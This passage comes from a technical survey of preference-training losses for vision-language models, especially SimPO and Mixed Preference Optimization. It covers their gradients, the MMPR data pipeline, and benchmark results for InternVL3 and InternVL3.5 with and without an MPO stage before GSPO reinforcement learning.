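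An SFT loss on the chosen answers is another possible constraint. When Meng and colleagues added one to SimPO on Llama-3-8B Instruct, the mathematics score in that separate evaluation rose from 55.7% to 64.1%, close to the 68.7% before preference training. But the length-controlled score on AlpacaEval 2 dropped from 53.7% to 41.4%. *RainbowPO* reports a smaller drop in chat performance when an SFT term is added to length-normalised DPO. The term therefore seems more useful for tasks with exact answers than for open conversation. It also doesn't guarantee good results. ORPO, which also has an SFT term and no reference model, did poorly on the visual reasoning questions of M3CoT.

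### A test with a speech model

Evidence on SimPO in multimodal models is limited. Apart from a comparison with DPO on video captioning, one relevant experiment concerns speech. In *Fine-Tuning Large Multimodal Models for Automatic Pronunciation Assessment*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2-Audio, a 7-billion-parameter model that takes audio and text, to grade the English pronunciation of native Chinese speakers. The model had to score the sentence, each word and each speech sound in a prescribed format. The team simulated preference pairs by shifting scores up or down by two to four points.

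They report that SimPO alone sometimes made the model depart from the prompt's instructions, but they don't say how often. To prevent this, they added a cross-entropy (SFT) loss with a weight of 0.1.

Their settings may have contributed to the problem. They used $\beta=0.1$ and multiplied γ by β, so their margin of 0.5 counted as only 0.05. This β is common for DPO but is one-twentieth of the lowest value Meng and colleagues used for SimPO. With such a small β, a pair keeps about 95% of its starting weight even when the gap in average log-probability reaches 1, so the update hardly weakens as the model learns the pair. Rafailov and colleagues saw text degenerate when they trained without DPO's weighting, and something similar may have happened here.

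The combined loss did little to improve accuracy. The correlation with expert scores for individual speech sounds was 0.38 with and without SimPO, and most word and sentence scores changed by 0.01 or 0.02 in either direction. In a second test without scores for speech sounds, the correlation for sentence prosody fell from 0.78 to 0.73. If the cross-entropy loss was averaged over tokens, as is usual, it initially acted about twice as strongly as the SimPO term to raise the preferred answer's probability, so a result close to plain fine-tuning is unsurprising. The study does not compare SimPO with DPO, and its model takes no images. For VLMs, it mainly gives a reason to check that a model trained with SimPO still follows the required answer format.

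## MPO: combining preference, quality and generation losses

Unlike SimPO, Mixed Preference Optimization (MPO) keeps the DPO loss and adds two terms to it. Wang, Chen and colleagues developed it for InternVL2, a family of open VLMs, in *Enhancing the Reasoning Ability of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024), so its main results come from models that take images.

### Why written-out reasoning did not help

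Text models usually do better at mathematics when they write out their steps, but InternVL2-8B did not. It scored 58.3 on MathVista when it answered directly and 56.8 when it wrote out its reasoning first. MathVista's usual test set has 1,000 questions, so one model's 1.5-point drop could be chance, but Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in most of the open VLMs they tested.

They attribute it to a shift between training and generation. During pre-training and SFT, the model predicts each token from correct text that someone else wrote. When it answers a question, it predicts each token from its own earlier tokens, which may include mistakes that the training text would not. Longer answers give such mistakes more chances to occur. If each token had a 0.1% chance of introducing a mistake, an answer of five tokens would be free of mistakes 99.5% of the time, and a chain of thought of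 300 tokens only 74%.

Preference training seems a natural remedy because it can use the model's own answers, including the wrong ones, but DPO alone was not enough. With large amounts of data, the trained model could produce repetitive text or poor reasoning, since DPO can make even the chosen answer less likely.

The mismatch between training and inference depends on the data as much as on the loss. Like SFT, DPO doesn't generate text during training. It computes the probability of each token in a stored answer, with the preceding stored tokens as context. Any method trained on the model's own samples, including SFT, therefore reduces the mismatch to some extent. Unlike SFT, DPO also uses wrong answers.

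### The three terms

The MPO loss is a weighted sum:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MPO}}=w_p\,\mathcal{L}_p+w_q\,\mathcal{L}_q+w_g\,\mathcal{L}_g$$

The preference loss $\mathcal{L}_p$ is the standard DPO loss, $-\log\sigma(\beta m)$. The quality loss $\mathcal{L}_q$ comes from another method, binary classifier optimisation (BCO). With $r_w$ and $r_l$ for the implicit rewards of the chosen and the rejected answer, it is

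$$\mathcal{L}_q=-\log\sigma(r_w-\delta)\;-\;\log\sigma\big(-(r_l-\delta)\big)$$

The first part is small when the chosen answer's reward is well above $\delta$, a moving average of rewards from earlier in training. The second is small when the rejected answer's reward is well below $\delta$. MM-DPO uses the same symbol for a different quantity, its reward-model margin.

The generation loss $\mathcal{L}_g$ is the SFT loss on the chosen answer, divided by its length:

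$$\mathcal{L}_g=-\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x,v)}{|y_w|}$$

The weights are $w_p=0.8$, $w_q=0.2$ and $w_g=1$.

MPO uses the same β for every pair and has no reward model to measure how much better the chosen answer is, so it does not scale pairs by margin. A pair's influence still shrinks as the implicit margin grows, as in DPO. Only the SFT term is length-normalised. The DPO and BCO terms use sums over all the tokens of an answer, so long answers affect them as they do in standard DPO.

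### A classifier in place of a comparison

Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, designed BCO for feedback that comes without pairs, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer. They treat the implicit reward as the logit of a classifier that should output 1 for good answers and 0 for bad ones. Their main theorem links this classifier to DPO. With $\delta=0$, the classifier's loss on a pair is the logarithm of

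$$(1+e^{-r_w})(1+e^{r_l})=1+e^{-(r_w-r_l)}+\big(e^{-r_w}+e^{r_l}\big)$$

The DPO loss on the same pair is the logarithm of the sum of the first two terms on the right, $1+e^{-(r_w-r_l)}$. The bracket is always positive, so the classifier's loss is always larger than the DPO loss. Reducing the classifier's loss therefore lowers an upper bound on the DPO loss.

The bracket measures how loose that upper bound is, and $\delta$ is included to shrink it. Subtracting $\delta$ from both rewards leaves their difference and the DPO loss unchanged, but the bracket becomes $e^{-(r_w-\delta)}+e^{r_l-\delta}$, which is smallest when $\delta$ is halfway between the two rewards. An answer with only a thumbs-up has no paired answer from which to calculate a midpoint, so Jung and colleagues use the midpoint between the average reward of all good answers and that of all bad ones, smoothed with a moving average.

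The shift improved results in the BCO experiments, which trained two text models, StableLM-2-1.6B and Mistral-7B, on Anthropic HH and UltraFeedback and used GPT-4 as the judge. The plain classifier did worse than DPO. With the shift, it performed about as well as DPO overall, and somewhat better in two of the four combinations of model and dataset. BCO also corrects for good and bad answers belonging to different kinds of prompt. MPO doesn't need this correction because both answers in a pair share a prompt.

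BCO alone is therefore roughly a substitute for DPO on text, but this doesn't show what it adds when combined with DPO. Wang and colleagues say that it teaches the model the absolute quality of each answer, whereas DPO teaches only which answer is better. The formula supports this only in part. If $\delta$ is halfway between a pair's two rewards, each half of the quality loss equals $-\log\sigma(\beta m/2)$, and the total depends only on the gap $m$, as in DPO. The quality loss adds something to DPO only for pairs whose rewards are both high or both low compared with the running average.

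In the kitchen example, training lowered the chosen description's log-probability by 3 and the rejected one's by 15, so with $\beta=0.1$ the implicit rewards are −0.3 and −1.5.

| | Loss for the chosen answer | Loss for the rejected answer | Total quality loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\delta=0$ | 0.85 | 0.20 | 1.06 |
| $\delta=-0.9$ | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.88 |

With $\delta$ at zero, most of the loss comes from the chosen answer, and the gradient pushes its probability back up. But if the other pairs in the data behave like this one, a moving-average $\delta$ drifts to about −0.9. The chosen answer's reward is then well above average even though its probability has fallen. BCO with a moving $\delta$ therefore does little to counter a fall in probability shared by all chosen answers.

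The anchor term in mDPO has the same form as the first half of MPO's quality loss, but its threshold is fixed, so it continues to penalize a fall in the chosen answer's probability. In MPO, the SFT term does this instead, because it is the only term that depends on that probability without comparing it with anything else.

### How hard each term pushes

The gradient of the full loss shows how the terms share the work. MPO raises the log-probability of the chosen answer with a weight of

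$$0.8\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)+0.2\,\beta\,\sigma(\delta-r_w)+\frac{1}{|y_w|}$$

and lowers that of the rejected answer with a weight of

$$0.8\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)+0.2\,\beta\,\sigma(r_l-\delta)$$

At the first step all rewards are zero. If $\delta$ also starts at zero, the DPO term contributes a weight of $0.4\beta$ and the BCO term $0.1\beta$. These add up to $\beta/2$, the same weight as in standard DPO, so at this step MPO differs from DPO only in its SFT term.

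The next table gives the weights on the chosen answer at the first step and after the gap reaches 30, with $\beta=0.1$ and $\delta$ halfway between the two rewards.

| Tokens in the chosen answer | DPO and BCO, first step | DPO and BCO, gap of 30 | SFT, at both points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.050 | 0.007 | 0.500 |
| 20 | 0.050 | 0.007 | 0.050 |
| 200 | 0.050 | 0.007 | 0.005 |

MPO divides the SFT loss by the length of the chosen answer, so every chosen answer has the same total SFT weight regardless of length. At the start of training, the SFT term's gradient is ten times as large as that of the other two terms combined for a two-token answer, but only a tenth as large for a 200-token chain of thought. It becomes comparable on the long answer only as the model learns to separate the chosen and rejected answers. MPO is therefore closest to DPO on the long reasoning answers it was meant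 to improve.

The small SFT weight can still matter on long answers, because it stays at $1/|y_w|$ for as long as the pair remains in the data, while the DPO weight approaches zero once the pair is well separated. The BCO weight also shrinks as the gap grows, but somewhat more slowly. At a gap of 30, it is almost four times the DPO weight per unit of loss, because each answer is only half the gap away from the threshold.

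### Three million pairs without human labels

MMPR, the data set that accompanies MPO, has about 3 million preference pairs, which a pipeline produced without human comparisons. Wang and colleagues treat questions with a known answer differently from open questions.

For a question with a known answer, the model writes out its reasoning and then states a final answer in a fixed format. A script compares the final answer with the correct one. Responses that match go into a positive set, and those with a wrong answer or no clear result go into a negative set. Each preference pair combines one response from each set. *Mixed Preference Optimization*, OpenGVLab's training guide for the method, gives example commands that sample 32 responses per question and set the number of pairs per question to 15.

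Labeling answers with a script takes few resources and works for the long reasoning answers on which InternVL2 was weak, but the script checks only the final result. A model that guesses among four options will be right a quarter of the time, and the script then labels its answer as chosen, whatever the reasoning. The script also labels an answer as rejected if its reasoning is sound but it has a slip in the last line, or if it doesn't state its result in the required form. Questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong yield no pairs.

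Open questions, such as a request to describe a picture, have no single correct answer to check against. For these, the pipeline uses Dropout Next-Token Prediction (DropoutNTP). InternVL2-8B first answers with the image in view, and this becomes the chosen answer. The pipeline then cuts that answer in half and has the model complete it without the image, which produces the rejected answer.

In the kitchen example, the model might write "A wooden counter with a kettle on it, below a window" when given the picture. Given only the text "A wooden counter with a kettle" and no picture, it might continue "on it, next to the sink." The pair contrasts a continuation based on the picture with one based on the text alone. Such pairs target hallucination directly, and building them requires neither a stronger model nor an object detector.

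Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the chosen answers may be imperfect, but argue that an answer completed without the image will contain more hallucinations, so the order within the pair still holds. The DPO term needs only that order. However, BCO classifies the chosen answer as good in absolute terms, and the SFT term trains the model to reproduce it, including any hallucinated objects. Both terms are better suited to the pairs sorted by correctness, where the labels show whether each answer is right and not only which of the two is better.

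The public data are also incomplete, because OpenGVLab withheld instructions from users of the public InternVL demo for privacy. It warns that a reproduction may score lower on three benchmarks of general visual questions, including MMHal-Bench, and recommends adding more general visual question data. OpenGVLab also says that training uses only about 1 million of the 3 million pairs, with a setting for each source that controls how often its pairs appear.

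### Before and after training

The table compares InternVL2-8B before and after MPO, and includes the larger InternVL2-76B without MPO for comparison. MathVision contains competition-style mathematics problems with figures, MM-Vet has open-ended questions that combine several skills, and CRPE tests whether a model recognises relations between objects.

| Benchmark | InternVL2-8B | After MPO | Change | InternVL2-76B |
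|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3CoT | 59.3 | 79.2 | +19.9 | 65.4 |
| MathVista | 58.3 | 67.0 | +8.7 | 67.5 |
| MathVision | 20.4 | 25.7 | +5.3 | 23.7 |
| MM-Vet | 54.2 | 56.2 | +2.0 | 65.7 |
| LLaVA-Wild | 73.2 | 76.7 | +3.5 | 99.3 |
| POPE | 86.9 | 88.1 | +1.2 | 89.0 |
| CRPE | 75.0 | 75.4 | +0.4 | 77.8 |
| MMHal-Bench (0–6) | 3.3 | 3.5 | +0.2 | 3.8 |

All eight scores rose, with large gains on the three reasoning benchmarks and small gains on the others. On MathVista, the 8B model came within half a point of a model almost ten times its size, but it remained more than 22 points behind on LLaVA-Wild, where a judge model grades open answers. MPO improved the skill for which it had the most checkable data, without the loss of general ability that DPO caused in some experiments on other VLMs.

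The 8.7-point gain on MathVista is the difference between the trained model's chain-of-thought score and the original model's direct-answer score. When both models use chain of thought, the gain is 10.2 points, from 56.8 to 67.0. Chain of thought had lowered the original model's score by 1.5 points, and training fixed this weakness, which had motivated the method. The team also reports that MPO improved InternVL2-76B's reasoning.

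The gain of almost 20 points on M3CoT should be interpreted more cautiously. It put an 8-billion-parameter model well above GPT-4o, which scored 64.3, although GPT-4o did better on MathVision, MM-Vet, LLaVA-Wild, CRPE and MMHal-Bench. The gain more likely comes from familiar questions than from a general improvement in reasoning, because OpenGVLab lists 66,457 training pairs from ScienceQA, a collection of school science questions that is also the source of part of M3CoT.

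None of these figures compares MPO with standard DPO on the same pairs.

### SFT on the same chosen answers

A second comparison uses more similar training data for the two models. The team trained InternVL2-8B by SFT on the chosen answers alone. With chain of thought, this model scored 67.8 on M3CoT, and the MPO model scored 79.2.

SFT thus raised the model's score by 8.5 points from 59.3, and MPO raised it a further 11.4. The first gain needs no preference pairs, because it comes from training on correct answers that the model wrote itself, a technique known as rejection sampling. The second gain comes from the rejected answers, since SFT doesn't use them, and it suggests that the model can learn a good deal from wrong reasoning.

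But the 11.4-point gain is over SFT. Standard DPO also learns from rejected answers, so it might produce some or all of the same gain. Crediting the gain to MPO requires an experiment that compares MPO with DPO, preferably DPO with an SFT term.

### Ten losses, with and without the SFT term

The main evidence on this point is an ablation on M3CoT that compares ten preference losses for training InternVL2-8B, each with and without the SFT term. Most of the ten are closely related to DPO.

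| Loss | How it differs from standard DPO |
|---|---|
| DPO | – |
| RSO | Replaces the logistic loss with a hinge loss, which is zero once a pair is separated by enough |
| IPO | Pulls the gap towards a fixed target with a squared error, so the gap has no reason to keep growing |
| cDPO | Assumes that a small share of the labels are wrong and softens every label accordingly |
| Robust DPO | Makes the same assumption, but corrects the loss so that the errors cancel on average |
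| BCO | Classifies each answer separately as good or bad |
| SPPO | Pulls the reward of each chosen answer towards one fixed value and that of each rejected answer towards another |
| AOT | Compares the distribution of chosen rewards with that of rejected rewards, instead of comparing pair by pair |
| TR-DPO | Updates the reference model during training |
| ORPO | Has no reference model and combines an SFT loss with a term for the odds of the two answers |

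DPO and its close relatives improved the model on their own, but models trained this way gained little from chain-of-thought reasoning compared with answering directly. With the SFT term added, chain-of-thought reasoning began to help. DPO and BCO, each with the SFT term, were the strongest candidates, so Wang and colleagues chose these two for the combined loss.

The SFT loss on the chosen answers fixes the original problem, and anyone who trains with DPO can add it, as Zhang and colleagues did in MM-DPO. MPO is distinct only in adding a second preference loss, BCO, which gets a fifth of the weight. BCO's contribution should be measured against DPO with the SFT loss, trained on the same data. The 19.9-point gain over the untrained model and the 11.4-point lead over SFT both include everything that DPO and the SFT loss achieve without BCO.

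The structure of the loss suggests that BCO may contribute only modestly. Its gradient matches DPO's at the start of training, its weight is only 0.2, and for a pair whose rewards are centred on $\delta$, it depends on the same reward gap as DPO. It can still help where DPO has stopped learning from a pair, or where both answers have unusually low rewards.

The way the team selected the losses also tends to inflate the main M3CoT result. With ten losses in two versions each, some will score higher by chance than they would in a second run. The team picked the best two on M3CoT and then reported the combination's score on the same benchmark, so that score benefits from the same luck. The gains on MathVista and MathVision are less affected, because the choice did not depend on them.

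The ablation used the settings suggested in each loss's own paper, but the same learning rate for all losses. This reasonably limits the compute needed for twenty training runs, but it doesn't ensure that each method runs with its best settings. The suggested settings come largely from work on text models, and a learning rate that suits one loss can ruin training with another, as happened with SimPO on Pythia.

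ORPO's poor result in this ablation could mean that a reference model is useful for visual reasoning, but it could equally mean that the learning rate was too high for a method without one. A search over learning rates for ORPO alone would distinguish the two explanations.

The ablation's ten losses do not include SimPO, β-DPO or MM-DPO, so it does not rank MPO against them. SimPO and β-DPO predate MPO, which came out in November 2024, and MM-DPO appeared a few months later. The ablation includes losses that handle noisy labels, update the reference model during training or classify single answers, but none that varies β with the margin or normalises the reward by length as SimPO does.

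### Tests outside the InternVL team

Other developers soon adopted MPO. *Kwai Keye-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a VLM trained with MPO after SFT, using 580,000 preference samples. These included 400,000 from open data sets, 90,000 with text only and 30,000 ranked by people. The developers used MPO to improve answers that do not involve extended reasoning, which is almost the opposite of its original purpose. This shows that MPO fits into a production pipeline, but there is no equivalent DPO stage to compare it with. The InternVL team has also kept MPO in its later models.

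In *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026) at Huawei tested MPO more directly, on Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B-Instruct, a newer and larger VLM. Their simplified version combined the DPO and SFT losses without the BCO term, and did not divide the SFT loss by length. It did worse than DPO alone in most domains of their in-house benchmark. They suspect that the SFT loss makes the model overfit to simple examples.

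Counting was an exception. The base model tended to state a number before counting, which lowered its accuracy, and the SFT term trained it to count step by step before answering. This is similar to the problem MPO was designed to solve in InternVL2. An SFT term seems to help when the chosen answers can correct a flaw in how the model answers, but it may do harm when the model already answers well.

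The simplification affects how far the result carries over. In one set of runs on MMPR, Yu and colleagues set both β and the SFT coefficient to 0.001. At the first step, the SFT weight on the chosen answer is 0.001, twice the DPO weight of 0.0005, regardless of the answer's length. In the original MPO with $\beta=0.1$, the SFT weight for a 200-token answer is a tenth of the combined weight of the other two terms. Relative to the preference loss, Yu and colleagues' version therefore gives about twenty times as much weight to copying a 200-token chosen answer. The chosen answers came from InternVL models, so copying them also meant adopting another model's style.

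The training curves are consistent with this. With the simplified MPO, the loss fell quickly, slowed, then fell quickly again. Yu and colleagues think that the model first adapted to the format of the foreign answers and only then learnt from the preferences. When they separated the two stages by running SFT on the chosen answers and then DPO on the resulting model, training was steadier and ended with a lower loss than with DPO alone or MPO. They report this as a convergence result, and a lower training loss does not guarantee better answers.

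They also tested the way MMPR labels its reasoning pairs. They sampled 32 answers per question from Qwen3-VL itself, using the training questions of M3CoT, AI2D (diagrams) and ChartQA (charts). For one set of pairs, they sorted the answers by whether the final result was correct. For the other, a judge model scored each answer against a checklist of essential facts and intermediate steps written for that question. They trained on both sets with standard DPO and no SFT term.

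| Training pairs | AI2D | ChartQA | M3CoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 84.10 | 82.32 | 77.00 |
| Sorted by final result | 78.53 | 75.48 | 73.45 |
| Sorted by checklist | 85.95 | 83.02 | 79.11 |

Training on pairs sorted by result lowered the model's scores on all three benchmarks by 3.6 to 6.8 points, while training on pairs sorted by checklist raised them by 0.7 to 2.1 points. Lucky guesses with bad reasoning could explain the drop, but other differences between the methods could too. The checklist method also picked the pairs with the widest score margins and limited how often one answer could appear.

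For MPO, the experiment's result can be explained in two ways. InternVL2-8B started at 59.3 on M3CoT and had much to gain from any correct reasoning, whereas Qwen3-VL started at 77.0, near the level InternVL2 reached after training, and may need finer labels to improve further. Alternatively, the missing SFT term may have allowed the damage, as the InternVL team's experience with DPO alone suggests. Training Qwen3-VL on the same result-sorted pairs with the full MPO loss would help decide between these explanations.

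## What MPO added to the InternVL3 and InternVL3.5 models

The InternVL team kept MPO in its next two model families and published reasoning scores before and after MPO for fifteen models, the largest with 241 billion parameters. The scores show how much an MPO stage adds to models that already reason fairly well after SFT, but not how much standard DPO would have added, because none of the comparisons includes a model trained with DPO alone.

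### InternVL3: a short stage after fine-tuning

*InternVL3* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes seven VLMs released in April 2025. After pre-training, each model went through SFT on 21.7 million samples and then MPO on about 300,000, or 1.4% as many. The MPO questions cover general visual questions, science, charts, mathematics, documents and text in images. The SFT versions of the 8B, 38B and 78B models generated answers for the preference pairs, and all seven models trained on the same data.

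The SFT term inside MPO uses the token weighting from pre-training, which divides by the square root of an answer's length instead of by the length itself, as in the original. A token in a 200-token chain of thought therefore has a tenth of the weight of a token in a two-token answer, instead of a hundredth.

The team tested the models on seven benchmarks. MathVerse, DynaMath and WeMath also test visual mathematics, and LogicVista tests logical reasoning. DynaMath counts a problem as solved only if the model solves every variant. The table gives the average score before and after MPO, then the change in points on each benchmark.

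| Model | Average | MMMU | MathVista | MathVision | MathVerse | DynaMath | WeMath | LogicVista |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 24.6 → 25.1 (+0.5) | 0.0 | −1.4 | +5.0 | +0.6 | +1.6 | −1.3 | −1.3 |
| 2B | 30.7 → 32.4 (+1.7) | −0.5 | −2.0 | −0.3 | +2.1 | +1.2 | +4.3 | +6.9 |
| 8B | 41.4 → 44.3 (+2.9) | +0.8 | +4.2 | +4.6 | +2.9 | +2.7 | +4.4 | +0.9 |
| 9B | 41.6 → 43.1 (+1.5) | −1.3 | +2.7 | −1.3 | +3.1 | +3.7 | +1.3 | +2.7 |
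| 14B | 46.2 → 49.9 (+3.7) | 0.0 | +4.6 | +6.0 | +5.6 | +3.4 | +4.9 | +1.3 |
| 38B | 48.3 → 52.8 (+4.5) | +0.8 | +3.9 | 0.0 | +3.1 | +13.1 | +6.9 | +4.0 |
| 78B | 50.5 → 54.6 (+4.1) | 0.0 | +5.0 | +7.9 | +6.8 | +3.4 | +3.6 | +2.4 |

Every average rose, but some of the gains depend heavily on one or two benchmarks. At 1B, the whole gain came from MathVision, and the other six scores fell by 0.3 points on average. At 2B, almost all of it came from WeMath and LogicVista. About 40% of the 38B model's gain came from DynaMath, where it scored 22.2 before MPO, lower than the 8B model. MPO may have repaired a particular weakness there. Without DynaMath, the 38B model's average gain would be 3.1 points. Only the 8B, 14B and 78B models improved on all six benchmarks other than MMMU, and none of their average gains depended heavily on any one of those six.

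MMMU scores hardly changed at any model size. The benchmark tests academic knowledge as well as reasoning, which could be why a short training stage on the models' own answers made so little difference. MathVista scores fell for the two smallest models and rose by 2.7 to 5.0 points for the rest. The 8B model gained 4.2 points, about half the 8.7 reported for InternVL2-8B, although the InternVL2-8B figure compared direct answers before training with chain-of-thought answers after it.

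After MPO, the smallest models could often produce a better answer than the one they gave on a single attempt. Zhu and colleagues sampled eight answers per question and had a separate 8-billion-parameter critic model choose the best one. This raised the 1B model's average from 25.1 to 35.0, but the 78B model's only from 54.6 to 56.5. Part of the small model's gain comes from the critic's own knowledge.

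### Whether the algorithm explains the gain

Zhu and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to the training algorithm, arguing that the MPO data are a subset of the SFT data. The questions may be a subset, but the answers can hardly be, because the models generated them after SFT. MPO therefore trained each model on new text, including wrong answers that SFT would never use.

For the 1B and 2B models, that text came from models at least four times their size, so training on it was partly distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one. The largest models had no stronger teacher in the InternVL3 family, but they could still benefit from training on their own correct answers. For InternVL2-8B, this kind of training alone produced 8.5 of the 19.9 points gained on M3CoT.

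The source of the answers may also help explain why the gains differ between models. The three models that wrote the answers gained 3.8 points on average, and the other four gained 1.9. The 8B and 9B models are close in size, but the 8B model trained partly on its own answers and gained almost twice as much. However, the 9B model uses a different language model, which could also account for the difference, and the 14B model gained 3.7 points without writing any of the answers.

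The InternVL3 comparison includes no model trained on the same 300,000 samples by SFT alone or by DPO with an SFT term, so it can't separate the effect of the algorithm from the effect of the new text. It does show that the MPO stage as a whole, including its data, helped at most model sizes.

### InternVL3.5: MPO before online reinforcement learning

*InternVL3.5* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, August 2025) used MPO as the first of two stages in a scheme called Cascade RL. MPO is the offline stage, in which the model learns from stored answers. In the online stage that follows, the model keeps writing new answers and learns from their scores.

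The MPO stage used about 200,000 pairs. For the online stage, the team used the stored answers to estimate how often a model solved each question, and kept questions with a success rate between 20% and 80%. Adding questions from newer data sets brought the total to about 70,000 questions.

The online algorithm is Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO). For each question, the model samples a group of $G$ answers, and each answer $y_i$ receives a reward $r_i$. GSPO then computes how much better or worse the answer is than the rest of its group:

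$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the model writes eight answers, and the two correct ones receive a reward of 1 and the others 0. Subtracting the mean of 0.25 and dividing by the standard deviation of 0.43 gives each correct answer a value of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, the rewards don't differ and the model learns nothing from the question, so the team removed very easy and very hard questions.

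Training raises the probability of answers with positive values and lowers that of the others. GSPO measures the change in probability since sampling with a ratio:

$$s_i=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x,v)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid x,v)}\right)^{1/|y_i|}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the version of the model that wrote the answer. The exponent makes $s_i$ an average change per token, which normalises for length much as SimPO does. Once $s_i$ has moved a set distance from 1 in the intended direction, the answer stops contributing to the gradient. This limits each update, and the online stage uses no separate reference model.

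The next table shows the average on the same seven benchmarks after each stage. The models labelled 30B and 241B are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

| Model | After SFT | After MPO | After GSPO | Gain from MPO | Further gain from GSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 25.7 | 29.1 | 33.8 | +3.4 | +4.7 |
| 2B | 38.5 | 41.1 | 50.7 | +2.6 | +9.6 |
| 4B | 49.4 | 52.3 | 57.4 | +2.9 | +5.1 |
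| 8B | 53.6 | 56.3 | 60.3 | +2.7 | +4.0 |
| 14B | 54.9 | 56.6 | 62.0 | +1.7 | +5.4 |
| 30B | 52.7 | 56.1 | 59.0 | +3.4 | +2.9 |
| 38B | 57.7 | 61.4 | 66.0 | +3.7 | +4.6 |
| 241B | 60.4 | 62.4 | 66.9 | +2.0 | +4.5 |

In InternVL3.5, MPO added 2.8 points on average and GSPO added another 5.1. Wang and colleagues report a largest MPO gain of 3.5 points, but their scores for the 38B model give 3.7. The gains roughly grew with model size in InternVL3 but not in InternVL3.5, where the 1B model improved by 3.4 points instead of 0.5. MathVista rose at every size, by 0.3 to 4.6 points, and MMMU rose for six of the eight models. The poor results for small InternVL3 models therefore don't show that MPO needs a large model.

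MPO and GSPO improved different skills. GSPO raised WeMath scores by about ten points on average, and by 20.4 for the 2B model. MPO raised LogicVista scores by 3.4 points on average, but five of the eight models then scored lower after GSPO. The 30B model fell from 59.7 to 55.7, slightly below its score after SFT.

The claimed headline improvement of 16 points over InternVL3 is for the 8B model, whose average score rose from 44.3 to 60.3. MPO contributed 2.7 of those points and GSPO contributed 4.0. The other 9.3 were already present after SFT and reflect the new language model and training data.

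### What each stage costs

A separate experiment on the 8B model compares MPO alone, GSPO alone and the two in sequence.

| Training after SFT | GPU hours | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53.6 | – |
| MPO | about 300 | 56.3 | +2.7 |
| GSPO, one episode | about 5,500 | 57.3 | +3.7 |
| GSPO, two episodes | about 11,000 | 58.2 | +4.6 |
| MPO, then GSPO | about 5,800 | 60.3 | +6.7 |

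MPO achieved almost three-quarters of the gain from one episode of GSPO with about a twentieth of the compute. The gains from the two methods also added up, since GSPO gained 3.7 points without MPO and 4.0 points after it. A second episode of GSPO took another 5,500 hours and added 0.9 points, so the 300 hours of MPO were a much better use of compute.

Wang and colleagues say that the combination needs only half the GPU hours of GSPO, which holds when GSPO runs for two episodes. Compared with one episode of GSPO, the combination uses about 5% more GPU hours and scores 3.0 points higher.

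The 300 hours probably don't include writing and checking the stored answers, whereas online training generates its answers as it runs. The saving is real for a team that already has the data or can share it between several models, as this team did, but a team starting from nothing would save less.

This is the best evidence for keeping an offline stage before online reinforcement learning, but it comes from one model size. The combined run also trained on the MPO pairs, which GSPO alone did not use, so some of its lead could come from the additional data. The experiment does not show that the offline stage has to be MPO. DPO with an SFT term, or SFT on the chosen answers, might prepare the model equally well for GSPO.

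### MPO and its alternatives in 2026

Some developers still use MPO, usually as one step among several. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) describes an open model for text, images, video and audio, released in April. After SFT, the developers apply MPO to visual questions, with pairs sorted by whether the answer is correct. They then run four rounds of reinforcement learning, first on text, then on images, then on all types of input together, and finally on text again. These rounds use an adapted form of GSPO, so the order of training resembles that of InternVL3.5.

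NVIDIA describes its MPO loss as a combination of DPO and BCO, and mentions no SFT term. If the term is absent, this version lacks the part that made chain-of-thought reasoning start to help in the M3CoT ablation. With reasoning switched on, the model scored 82.8 on MathVista, up from 75.5 for its predecessor, but NVIDIA also changed the language model, the data and other parts of the training, so the increase is weak evidence of MPO's effect.

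*RiverONE* (June 2026), a report on a specialist VLM for calibration tasks, also applies MPO after SFT, with three weighted loss terms. In its preference pairs, the preferred answer is more scientifically correct or fits the image better. The simplified MPO of Yu and colleagues leaves out BCO. Because the name MPO covers different losses, a result for one version may not apply to another.

The MPO data have also been used without the MPO loss. *AMALIA-VL* (2026) presents an open VLM for European Portuguese whose last training stage is standard DPO. Its developers found few public preference data sets for VLMs, so they combined their own synthetic pairs with safety data and 100,000 samples from InternVL3.5's MPO data set.

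*Ministral 3* (2026) describes online DPO, another replacement for offline preference training. For each prompt, the current model writes two answers and a reward model ranks them, so the pairs change as the model does. The developers report that online DPO matched human preferences significantly better than SFT or offline DPO and helped prevent endless answers. However, the reward model is text-based, so it presumably can't check an answer against the image.

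Other developers go straight from SFT to reinforcement learning. *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (January 2026) and *LoopVL* (September 2026) both describe this sequence. LoopVL's reinforcement learning used only 6 million tokens, compared with 16.8 billion for SFT. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) describes a foundation model for science whose training has a final step after SFT and reinforcement learning. Its developers train separate general and specialist policies, then combine their abilities in one model through on-policy distillation, in which the model learns from feedback on its own answers.

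These reports are too few to show how common each approach is, and most don't test what an MPO stage would have added. The InternVL team does not appear to have published an InternVL4 report by October 2026, so it is unclear whether the team would still train with MPO before reinforcement learning.

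## The same preference pair under each loss

To compare the losses on the same pair, suppose a VLM answers a question about a chart. The chosen answer works through the chart in 200 tokens, and the rejected one reaches a wrong result in 100. The numbers are invented and describe a model partway through training.

| Answer | Tokens | Log-probability, reference | Log-probability, policy | Average per token, reference | Average per token, policy |
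|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 200 | −190 | −180 | −0.95 | −0.90 |
| Rejected | 100 | −65 | −70 | −0.65 | −0.70 |

Training has raised the chosen answer's log-probability by 10 and lowered the rejected one's by 5, so this pair shows no likelihood displacement.

### Why DPO and SimPO disagree about the pair

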